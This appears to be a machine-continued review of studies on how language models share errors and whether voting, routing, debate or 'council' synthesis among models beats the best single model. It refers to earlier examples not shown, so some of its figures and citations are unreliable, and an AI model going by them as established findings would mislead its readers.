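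If more than half the programmers write programs that fail on certain inputs, adding versions makes the vote less reliable on those inputs, as enlarging the panel did for the misleading questions in the jury example. Eckhardt and Lee construct cases in which a large panel is less reliable than a single program.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one team may then be easy for the other, which in principle lowers the chance of a joint failure. Bishop describes an example from a nuclear reactor project, where two programs had faults in similar functions but never failed together because one could only produce a false 1 and the other only a false 0.

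The theory carries over to language models if θ(x) is the share of models that answer question x wrongly. It probably understates how often models fail together, because it assumes that each version is a separate random draw, whereas many language models are modified copies of the same base model. Independence is easier to test in language models, because they err often enough that a few thousand questions will suffice. For software that has to be extremely reliable, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence.

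### Same wrong answer, different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement, covering more than 350 models. The researchers used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

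| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong options were picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm (4 options) | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face (mostly 10 options) | 42% | 13% |

The 60% is the share of two models' joint errors that a comparison of their answers would miss. It is not the share of all questions on which both models fail, or the correlation between their errors. In the earlier example, with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.4, both models are wrong on 4.6% of questions. If they agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer on about 2.8% of all questions.

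Random picking is also a low baseline, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting. Suppose one wrong option on each question attracts three quarters of all mistaken answers and the other two share the rest equally. Two models with nothing else in common would then agree on 59% of the questions they both miss. So the Helm figure doesn't prove that the models resemble each other in any deeper way. This makes little difference to someone relying on their agreement, because a second model won't expose a mistake that every model tends to make.

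On Hugging Face, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different developers. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points, and models of similar size also agreed more often. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points.

More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. When both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 5 points more agreement on Hugging Face and nearly 14 on Helm. The Helm analysis had no data on size or architecture, which may account for some of the 14 points. An operator who picks the best model from each of several companies therefore avoids the shared errors linked to having the same developer, but still faces those linked to high accuracy.

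Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. Similar training texts alone seem unlikely to explain such a match, since typical pairs agree 60% of the time. A buyer who went by company names would have counted the two models as independent.

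Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. For typical pairs of models from different developers, the gaps between the models' ratings and the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This figure may be inflated, because if the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model appears too generous on it, which raises the correlation.

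In a simulation with these ratings, 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently at random, that share would have been about 0.3%. Some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the result shows that 20 separate decisions can be very similar.

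### A similarity measure that corrects for accuracy

Two good models often agree because both are usually right. The two independent models in the earlier example agreed 82% of the time by chance, and two independent models that are each right half the time would agree 50% of the time. An older measure, error consistency, takes the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides the result by its maximum possible value. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap.

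Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed that in a measure they call CAPA. For each question it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products, which gives the chance that they would pick the same option. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is:

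expected = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(m−1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option, and m is the number of options. The second term is the chance that two independent models choose the same wrong option. CAPA is (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

The figures below show the effect of the change on two models that are each wrong on 10% of four-option questions and both wrong on 4.6%. For simplicity, each model puts all its probability on one option.

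| When both are wrong, they give the same answer | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| always | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 60% of the time | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| never | 0.40 | 0.18 |

CAPA stays above zero in the last row because the models are still right on the same questions more often than they would be by chance. Its correction assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly, so tempting wrong options raise both CAPA and the agreement rate of Kim and colleagues.

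Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure and a partly different set of models, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

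Better models can have more correlated errors and still fail together less often. Suppose two models each err on 30% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, and their successors each err on 10%, with a correlation of 0.5. The share of questions that both get wrong falls from 15.3% to 5.5%. But when one of the newer models is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time, up from 51% for the older pair, so the newer models are slightly weaker checks on each other.

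Neither study includes a model from late 2026. Goel and colleagues used models from early 2025 or before, and the most recent ones named in the résumé test date from 2024. The link with accuracy suggests that today's models share a larger part of their remaining errors, but this extrapolates from older models well beyond the range that anyone measured.

### The forecasting study and its human comparison

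*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors, almost twice the 0.4 in the earlier examples. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models by now, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlations for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some outcomes may have been in the training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions on which all three models were both nearly certain and right. The average correlation was then 0.78.

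Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". But the human range comes from a 2014 article, and the Metaculus questions were resolved from 2019 onwards, so the humans and the models answered different questions.

The definition of error is a bigger problem, because every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. When something unlikely happens, everyone who called it unlikely has a large error in the same direction, however they arrived at their forecasts. Imagine two people who know nothing and each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, without any contact. If half the questions resolve "yes", the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the random forecasts a variance of about 0.083. The correlation between the two people's errors is then:

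0.25/(0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

The errors of two random number generators would be almost as correlated as those of the three language models. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't prove that the models think in a common way, and 0.1 to 0.3 would be surprisingly low even for people who never spoke to each other. The models' similarity may still be real, because the shared outcome contributes less to the correlation when forecasters know something and make smaller errors. A fair comparison needs individual human forecasts on the same 568 questions. Correlating the forecasts separately for questions that resolved "yes" and "no" would also help, because it removes the effect of the shared outcome.

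The 0.77 figure should not be used in the formulas for models that answer questions of fact, because part of the shared error is uncertainty about the future, which no panel could remove by voting. Using it would reduce three models to about 1.2 effective votes (Spiro gives 1.3).

Other results in the study are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores, the average squared error of a forecast, were between 0.16 and 0.18, while the combined forecast of the Metaculus users scored 0.084 on the same questions. So the outcomes were not very surprising, and much of the models' error was avoidable. However, the users could follow the news, while each model received only the question and a background text, so some of the overlap in the models' errors may come from facts that all three lacked.

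### What could cause shared errors

Spiro suggests that the models err alike because they learned from much the same internet text, developers tune them with similar human feedback, and they share the same basic design, the transformer. Spiro acknowledges that the study can't separate these causes. Kim and colleagues go a little further with regressions that link agreement to a shared developer and a shared architecture. But a developer tends to reuse its data, training methods and earlier models together, so any of them could explain the effect of a shared developer.

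Goel and colleagues found that the rise in similarity was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training may contribute. Using a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make models differ. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. To establish a cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

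The questions themselves can also cause shared errors. In the reactor project that Bishop describes, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of a safety program, and every fault found by comparing the versions came from a gap or an ambiguity in the specification. Two of those faults occurred in two versions. Knight and Leveson could largely rule out this cause because they had rewritten the passages of their specification that an earlier experiment had shown to be unclear. The studies of language models have no comparable safeguard. If a question can be read in two ways and most models answer the one that the test's author didn't intend, their answers count as shared errors.

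Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, and could even imitate the link between accuracy and agreement on wrong answers. Suppose 3% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong and two models make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong options. If each model actually answers 60% of the questions correctly, they agree on 36% of the questions that both supposedly miss. That figure rises to 50% if each answers 80% correctly, and to 89% at 95%, where most of the "errors" they share are correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

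Kim and colleagues assume the leaderboards' answer keys are correct, so errors in those keys may account for part of the rise on Helm. Such errors probably explain much less of the trend that Goel and colleagues found. On one of their two question sets, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got only about half the questions right, so a few wrong keys would have little effect among thousands of real mistakes.

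Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions are at least easy to look for. Experts can reread the questions on which most of the strong models give the same answer and are marked wrong. The operator can then correct or drop the faulty questions before calculating how often its models fail together.

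## Tests of whether combined answers beat the best single model

Language models often get the same questions wrong, but not always, so a combination of models could still beat its best member. Beating the average member is much easier, and a combination can do that while losing to the best one. A test's result therefore depends heavily on whether researchers compare the combination with its best member or its average one.

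### Four ways to combine models

In these tests, a majority vote usually selects the most common answer, even if it gets less than half the votes. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), for example, defines the result this way. In a variant called self-consistency, the software asks one model the same question many times and takes a vote over its answers. This corrects occasional mistakes, but not one that the model makes nearly every time.

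A router uses little more compute than a single model call because only the model it picks answers, but it has to choose that model from the wording of the question, before any answer is available.

In layered synthesis, a model uses other models' answers to write a new one. The Mixture-of-Agents design repeats this in layers, with models in each layer reading the previous layer's answers.

In a debate, every model first answers alone. In each later round, it sees all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and may revise. After a fixed number of rounds, the software takes a majority vote over the final answers. Three models that answer once and then debate for two rounds make nine calls, three times as many as a plain vote. A fair test of debate therefore has to check whether the extra rounds improve on an immediate vote, or on a larger vote that uses the same nine calls.

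### Votes among models of similar strength

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable large test of voting. It tested 15 models, mostly open ones, on 11 tasks, including school mathematics, graduate-level science, common misconceptions and exams in subjects such as virology and jurisprudence. Each team gave about 40 answers per question, split evenly among its members. Each member also worked alone, giving as many answers as the whole team and voting over them, so a team could not win just by making more attempts.

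To choose teams, Till and colleagues first scored each model on ten other subjects. They kept the 586 teams whose members' scores averaged at least 70% and varied little (a standard deviation of at most 5 points). Of these teams, 92% were more accurate than their best member. The average relative gain was 1.3%, or about one percentage point for a model that is right 75% of the time. The teams overlap heavily because they all come from the same 15 models, so they provide much less evidence than 586 separate tests would.

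| Selection of teams | Teams that beat their best member | Average gain over best member | Average gain over median member | Average gain over worst member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well matched | 92% | 1.3% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| Strong | 95% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Well matched | 90% | 1.2% | 4.5% | 11.9% |
| Random | 66% | 0.2% | 7.7% | 63.1% |

The random teams gained twice as much over their median member as the strong, well-matched teams did, but they gained almost nothing over their best member. The comparison with the median alone would make random teams look like the better design.

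The comparison with the best member is strict in one way, because Till and colleagues used the test results to identify that member, which an operator can't do in advance. But it is lenient in another, because the scores are averages over 11 different tasks and a team benefits when its members are good at different ones. Till and colleagues expect that on a narrow task, it may often be better to rely on the strongest model alone. A hospital chatbot that answers only questions about drug doses would be such a case.

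Strong models also gained more reliably than weak ones, which is surprising because Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Till and colleagues suggest that when a strong model gets a question wrong, it tends to give the same wrong answer each time. Asking it 40 times then helps little, but a different model may outvote it. Weak models' wrong answers are more random, so combining repeated answers from one weak model already cancels out many mistakes.

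Chen found a similar advantage with newer models. Chen selected six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on hard multiple-choice questions, from a pool that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combining answers from three different models was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three answers from the best model. This is the average over 60 ways of dividing the data, and the mixed group did better in all of them. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between answers from the same model, so three answers were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes in the first case and 1.2 in the second. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could be due to chance.

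### Votes among models of unequal strength

Chen also tested all 455 groups of three from 15 models that ranged from the most capable to cheap ones such as GPT-5-nano. On average, the majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on the hard questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. The theory predicts this when two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

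Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, also found that a majority vote did worse than the best single model, this time with a larger panel. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, without internet access. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. The majority vote got 257 questions right (84.3%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone got 276 right (90.5%).

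The vote beat 11 of its 15 members, the weakest of which scored 57.7%, and it scored almost 10 points above the average member. But the members' errors must have been strongly correlated, because fifteen independent voters who are each right 75% of the time, about the average here, would have a correct majority on roughly 98% of questions. Manrique and colleagues report that models which miss a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, while Kim and colleagues found 60% for pairs of models on four-option questions. The two figures may not be comparable. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then every question missed by only one model counts as 100%, which raises the average.

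At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 models picked among four options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7%. Manrique and colleagues conclude from the 98.4% figure that the collective "knows" the answer but no unsupervised method can recover it. The figure doesn't support the first half of that conclusion. For the same reason, the gap between 84.3% and 98.4% is little guide to how much a better voting rule could gain.

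Some of the models' shared failures also come from the questions. All 15 models missed the same five questions. One refers to a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and Manrique and colleagues class another as ambiguous. In two others, the correct option was one like "both" or "none of the above", which models tend to avoid in favour of a concrete answer. Avoiding such options is a weakness the models share, but it probably matters more in exams than in legal practice.

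### A medical vote with no single-model comparison

News coverage presented a vote among seven open models as a remedy for false medical answers. Hamed and Rocha (2026) describe the method in *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*. Each model translates an everyday description of symptoms into recognised medical terms with their official identifiers. According to Binghamton University, where part of the work was done, every model has to consult an authoritative database of medical terminology before it answers. The software then compares the seven results.

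ICT&health's *Seven-AI voting system reduces medical hallucinations* (2026) reports on more than 10,000 runs. About 77% of the outputs had support from at least four of the seven models, and the rest had support from at least two. The researchers saw no invented terms in the final output.

These figures measure support among the models, and ICT&health gives no accuracy for the vote or for the best single model. A term in the database can still be wrong for the patient's symptoms. The database lookup alone could explain the absence of invented terms, since a model that has to choose from a list of real terms has little opportunity to invent one. To find out what the vote adds, researchers would have to run each model with the database but without the vote, and have clinicians check the results. About 23% of the outputs had the support of only two or three models, so the system accepted many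 answers that a strict majority rule would have rejected.

### Software that learns which model to trust

A majority vote counts every model's answer equally, but software called a router could learn from past questions which model to trust. Chen tested four routers with a pool of 15 models on 480 questions from four benchmarks. Always using the best single model gave 92.3% accuracy, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have given 96.7%, so a router could gain at most 4.4 percentage points.

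The simplest router, which learned from the words in each question, was right on 90.6% of questions it had not seen, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. That is 9% of the gain a perfect router would have achieved, and the uncertainty is so large that the true effect could be a substantial loss. A more elaborate router, which predicted whether each model would be right, did slightly worse than the best single model. Another, trained to name the best model directly, lost more than a perfect router would have gained. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a short description of every model's strengths and asked it to choose. It always chose the best overall model, so its accuracy was the same as that model's.

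Chen concludes that the wording of a question contains little information about which model will be right when the leading models disagree. The test may also have been too small to reveal it, since a difference of 4.4 points on 480 questions leaves only about 21 questions to learn from. An operator with a million past questions, or with models that specialise in different subjects, might do better.

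Software can choose between models better when it has some answers to compare. Chen also built a cascade in which GPT-5-nano answers each question five times. If the answers disagree too much, the question goes to Claude Opus 4.8. On new questions, this was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than sending the same share of questions to Opus at random. The cascade lowers the cost of reaching a given accuracy, but this result does not show that the two models together are more accurate than Opus alone.

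In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026), three small models answer each question, and a separate program estimates which answer is most likely to be right. The program bases its estimate on how similar the answers are in meaning, how confident each model is, how well another model rates the reasoning, and how accurate each model has been on that kind of question. Kallem trained it on questions with known answers from four benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 60.3%, against 55.6% for the best single model on each benchmark and 52.2% for a majority vote.

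In a simpler version that scored 59.1%, removing the information about similarity cut accuracy to 54.0%, and removing the models' confidence and track records cut it to 55.3%. Both results are below the best single model, so the program seems to need information about both how far the models agree and which of them are more reliable.

This result calls for caution because each benchmark contributed only 200 test questions, so the gains amount to between 6 and 11 questions on each. The paper also describes a sample of 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions that has only 817. If some questions appeared twice, the program may have seen test questions during training. In one case study, "most models" repeat a myth about vaccines while two give the truthful answer, which is impossible because the panel has only three models.

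### How often all the models fail

Chen also measured the all-wrong rate, β, on several kinds of questions, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. This is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, so it limits how accurate votes and routers can be.

| Questions | Models | Best single model | Perfect choice among models | All models wrong (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 competition mathematics problems | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
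| 63 programming contest problems | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| 130 graduate science questions, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

The 5.2% rate for mathematics comes from 17 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen also predicted this rate from the correlations between pairs of models, using the hidden-score model from Turkmen and colleagues, and got 2.1%. As the theory suggests, the prediction was accurate for pairs and became less accurate as more models were added.

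The grading may account for part of the difference. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model scored 97.3% on MATH-500, the full set of these problems, so it is odd that the best of 67 newer and older models scored only 83.6%. Chen's software matched answers automatically, and an earlier version had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. If the corrected version still rejects some right answers because of how they are written, it probably rejects them from many models at once, which would inflate β.

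The zero for science is also misleading, for the same reason as the 98.4% in the Colombian test. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all miss the same question only about once in three million questions. Chen confirmed that the format matters by removing the options from 79 of the science questions and having a panel of five AI judges grade the models' free responses. On 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%), every model was now wrong, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. Some questions written for multiple choice may be unclear without their options, which would account for part of the increase in shared failures. Still, chatbot users rarely provide four answers to choose from, so the free-response figure is closer to their situation.

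### The two versions of the Council paper

Long answers are hard to vote on because two reports on the same subject are never identical. Synthesis avoids this problem by having a model write a new report. In Andrej Karpathy's open-source *LLM Council* (2025), several models answer and review one another's anonymized answers, then a "chairman" model writes the final text.

A paper on a similar system changed its claims considerably within five months. The April 2026 version describes "Council Mode", in which a model combines answers from three others, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On HaluEval, a benchmark of false statements, the system had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 16.7% for the best single model. On TruthfulQA it scored 82.6%, compared with 74.8%. Replacing the synthesis with a majority vote raised the hallucination rate to 14.2%, and using three copies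 of GPT-5.4 instead of three different models raised it to 15.6%. That version concluded that the system delivers "highly reliable and factually grounded responses".

The September version, *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains none of those results. The new system, Standard Council, collects answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.6 then lists the claims, agreements and conflicts it finds in them. In a separate call, Grok 4.6 writes the final answer from that list without seeing the original three answers. Wu and colleagues tested the system on 100 long research questions from DRACO, a benchmark published by the search company Perplexity. The models had no access to search, and another AI model graded each answer against a detailed list of criteria.

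Standard Council scored 71.0 out of 100, which is 6.2 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.3 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But it was only 0.47 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 (95% confidence interval −0.69 to 1.61), so the system, which makes five model calls for each question, may be no better than one call to Claude.

The separate analyst may not help either. Standard Council scored 1.87 points higher than a simpler method that merges the three answers in a single call. But on the 68 questions where the returned model labels matched, it scored 1.69 points lower. Wu and colleagues say that measuring the analyst's contribution would require a controlled experiment.

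They also checked which useful details the synthesis kept. The final answer met a criterion 99% of the time when all three models had met it, but 51% of the time when just one had. When none had, the final answer met it in only 2.3% of cases, so the synthesis seldom added useful details that all three models had missed.

The April instructions told the model to present a claim with high confidence when all the others agreed on it, while the September instructions warn that agreement alone does not establish truth. The scores can't be compared across versions because the models, questions and grading all changed, so the smaller advantage in September doesn't prove that the earlier one was false. However, the only current result for this system is a tie with its best member.

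### Debate against plain voting

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises two theories with opposite predictions about debate. Hu and colleagues treat each answer as evidence about an underlying concept and prove that, under certain conditions, debate beats a majority vote. Choi and colleagues assume that each model updates its belief according to how many others gave each answer. Under that assumption, the chance that a model is right is a martingale, meaning it stays the same on average from round to round.

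A simplified example shows how such a debate can reduce accuracy. Three models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. An immediate vote is right 64.8% of the time. Suppose instead that in every round each model adopts one of the previous round's answers at random. Average accuracy stays at 60%, but the models gradually come to agree. Once they all do, the vote is also right only 60% of the time, because the answers are no longer independent. Debate can help only if the models adopt a right answer more readily than a wrong one when shown both.

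Recent experiments are mixed, and most gains are small:

- *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compared debates among three different small models with debates among copies of one model. The mixed groups occasionally did better than the best group of copies, but mostly did not.
- *Hear Both Sides* (2026) proposes a debate method that filters the messages models exchange in order to preserve differing views. In one set of twelve comparisons with a majority vote, it won eight and lost four, with results ranging from 6.5 percentage points better to 7.4 points worse.
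- *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 54.04% for its debate method on a set of graduate science questions, against 52.53% for a simple majority vote among independent models. These percentages match 107 and 104 correct answers out of the 198 questions in the benchmark's hardest subset, a difference of three questions.

Debates also use more computing power, which gives them an unfair advantage in comparisons that don't account for it. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) cites two earlier studies to argue that debates among copies of the same model often fail to beat voting when both methods use the same amount of computing power.

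Debating doesn't prevent a correct minority from losing. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered independently and then debated for two rounds. Over 1,754 debates, the majority was right 74.3% of the time. In another 10%, one model was right but the other two outvoted it. A program that recognised every such case would raise accuracy to 84.3%. Presumably no model was right in the remaining debates.

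### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement between these studies disappears when the combined results are compared with both the average and the best member. The averages for the Colombian test and the Council are calculated from their members' published scores. For Kallem's panel, the average is the result of choosing a model at random.

| Combination | Average member | Best member | Combined result |
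|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 15 models on Colombian law | 74.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 |
| Vote of three small models (Kallem) | 45.0 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| Learned choice among the same three models | 45.0 | 55.6 | 60.3 |
| Standard Council | 66.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 |

Every combination beat the average member by at least 5 points. Both votes scored below the best member, and the Council tied with it. Only the learned choice clearly beat the best member, and that result comes from the study with the doubtful data.

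The average member is a reasonable comparison for an operator that does not know which model is best for its purpose, but an operator can often find out with little effort. In the Colombian study, the models ranked almost the same on multiple-choice questions as on free-text answers (rank correlation 0.94). The 305 questions were enough to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than each of the other models, so an operator could have used it alone.

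The same questions could not separate the next three models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2. An operator choosing among only those three would know that they were about equally good, but not which was best. Both Till et al. and Chen found gains from voting among models of similar ability, although nobody has tested this group. So voting is more promising when a test finds no clear winner than when it finds one.

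The evidence for voting also comes almost entirely from answers that software can match, such as a number or a letter. Till and colleagues restricted their tests to such answers for convenience. Manrique and colleagues also tested models on 737 free-text questions, where no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, but they report voting results only for the multiple-choice questions. The gain of one or two points from voting among well-matched models on exams may not carry over to the paragraphs a chatbot writes.

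The value of combining answers also depends on whether the operator can check them. On Chen's 63 programming problems, the best model failed on 11, and other models solved 6 of those. An operator with a good set of tests could run every model's program and keep one that passes, as in the acceptance test of Randell's recovery block. This would solve most of those six problems without a vote, even if only one of the 18 models had solved each. A question about Colombian law has no such test, so the software cannot distinguish one model's correct answer from another's wrong one.

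## Tests of whether agreement between models shows that an answer is right

Operators can use agreement between models to choose an answer, as in a vote, or to decide whether to accept an answer, withhold it or send the question to a person. For example, a hospital chatbot might send a question to a pharmacist when its models disagree. Its models have to be right almost every time they agree, and agree often enough that the pharmacist doesn't have to answer most of the questions, but the chatbot doesn't need to be more accurate than its best model.

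### Nine models in agreement

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item in the main dataset has two sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On that dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

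All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Independent voters of similar accuracy would have been unanimous on only about 3% of items, but right 99.99% of the time when they were. As the theory predicts, correlation between the models made unanimity more common and less reliable. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other 681 items.

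"Right" here means matching the most common answer among 100 human annotators, who often disagreed. Kohli drew a third of the 1,000 items from the group that divided annotators most, and at least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 items. The nine models were unanimously wrong on 29 items, but some of those answers may be defensible readings.

Ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap, though. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearer items, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a test with a fixed answer key in which models pick the better of two responses. Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would have 5.8 effective votes on the main dataset, but that comparison favors the humans. The right answer is the one that the 100 annotators chose most often, so on each item at least a third of them are right, whereas all nine models can be wrong.

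### Models from different families

Choosing models from different companies does not necessarily prevent shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from five families. Pairs of models judged the same claims in five datasets, and the researchers counted the false claims that both accepted. Error correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. Pairs within a family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, only slightly more than the 8.9% for pairs across families. A second method reversed this small difference, giving 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

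These figures come from probes rather than written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that read a verdict from the numbers a model computes internally. When the researchers adjusted both methods to call the same share of claims true, false agreement was 13.3% for written answers and 9.1% for the probes behind the 0.36 and 0.26 figures. The probes did better because they were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

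Lower correlation helped so little because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest is overlap that the models' error rates would produce by chance. The comparison was also slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two of the five families had only one model, and those two models were less accurate than average. Without them, mixing families lowered false agreement by 0.9 percentage points with one kind of probe and not at all with the other. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator learns much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

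### A claim and its opposite

Testing a pair of models normally requires questions with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without known answers, by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. For the nurse's question, the two claims could be "the right dose is 5 mg or less" and "the right dose is more than 5 mg". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error that the operator can count without knowing the right dose. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is the minimum possible rate of false agreement.

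The check misses errors that the models make consistently. Suppose both models have learned the dose for healthy kidneys. They accept "more than 5 mg" and reject "5 mg or less", as two well-informed models would if the right dose were 10 mg. Gorbett and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no analysis of the answers alone can distinguish these cases. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The check can therefore show that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%, but it misses the other four errors because they look like correct answers.

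In the experiments, many models answered yes too readily, which makes contradictions common and easy to catch. After the researchers corrected for this, the check found 30% to 78% of the false agreement in written answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims a typical pair of models accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. A low result therefore doesn't show that the models are usually right. A model trained to answer opposite claims consistently will seldom contradict itself, so the check will find almost nothing however often the model is wrong.

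### One model that agrees with itself

A cheaper method is to repeat the question to one model, as in self-consistency, and trust the answer if it keeps coming back.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. These models date from April 2025 and are old by current standards. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected the answers by putting each question to a model 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition.

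GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 on 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Its majority answer was wrong on 52% of all the GPQA results in this comparison, so strong agreement barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose majority answer was wrong on 36% of high-agreement results and 48% of all results. GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more often than mini but was no more accurate.

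The 48% figure shouldn't be applied to current models, which usually reason before they answer, because participants in this comparison didn't ask for reasoning. In another part of the study, asking mini to reason step by step cut its error rate on high-agreement questions from 39% to 28%. Ding also had no record of the exact model versions, but in a repeat with known versions on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did at the same accuracy.

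Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of 48 questions. An operator can filter out such answers by changing the order and keeping only the answers that stay the same. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that between 17.8% and 21.5% of the answers that ordinary language models in its comparison kept across eight orderings were still wrong.

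Ding studied agreement between different models only in a small exploratory test, which compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 questions (48% to 63%). The shared answer was wrong on 10 questions with Haiku, 10 with Sonnet and 6 with Opus, so between 21% and 45% of shared answers were wrong, depending on the pair.

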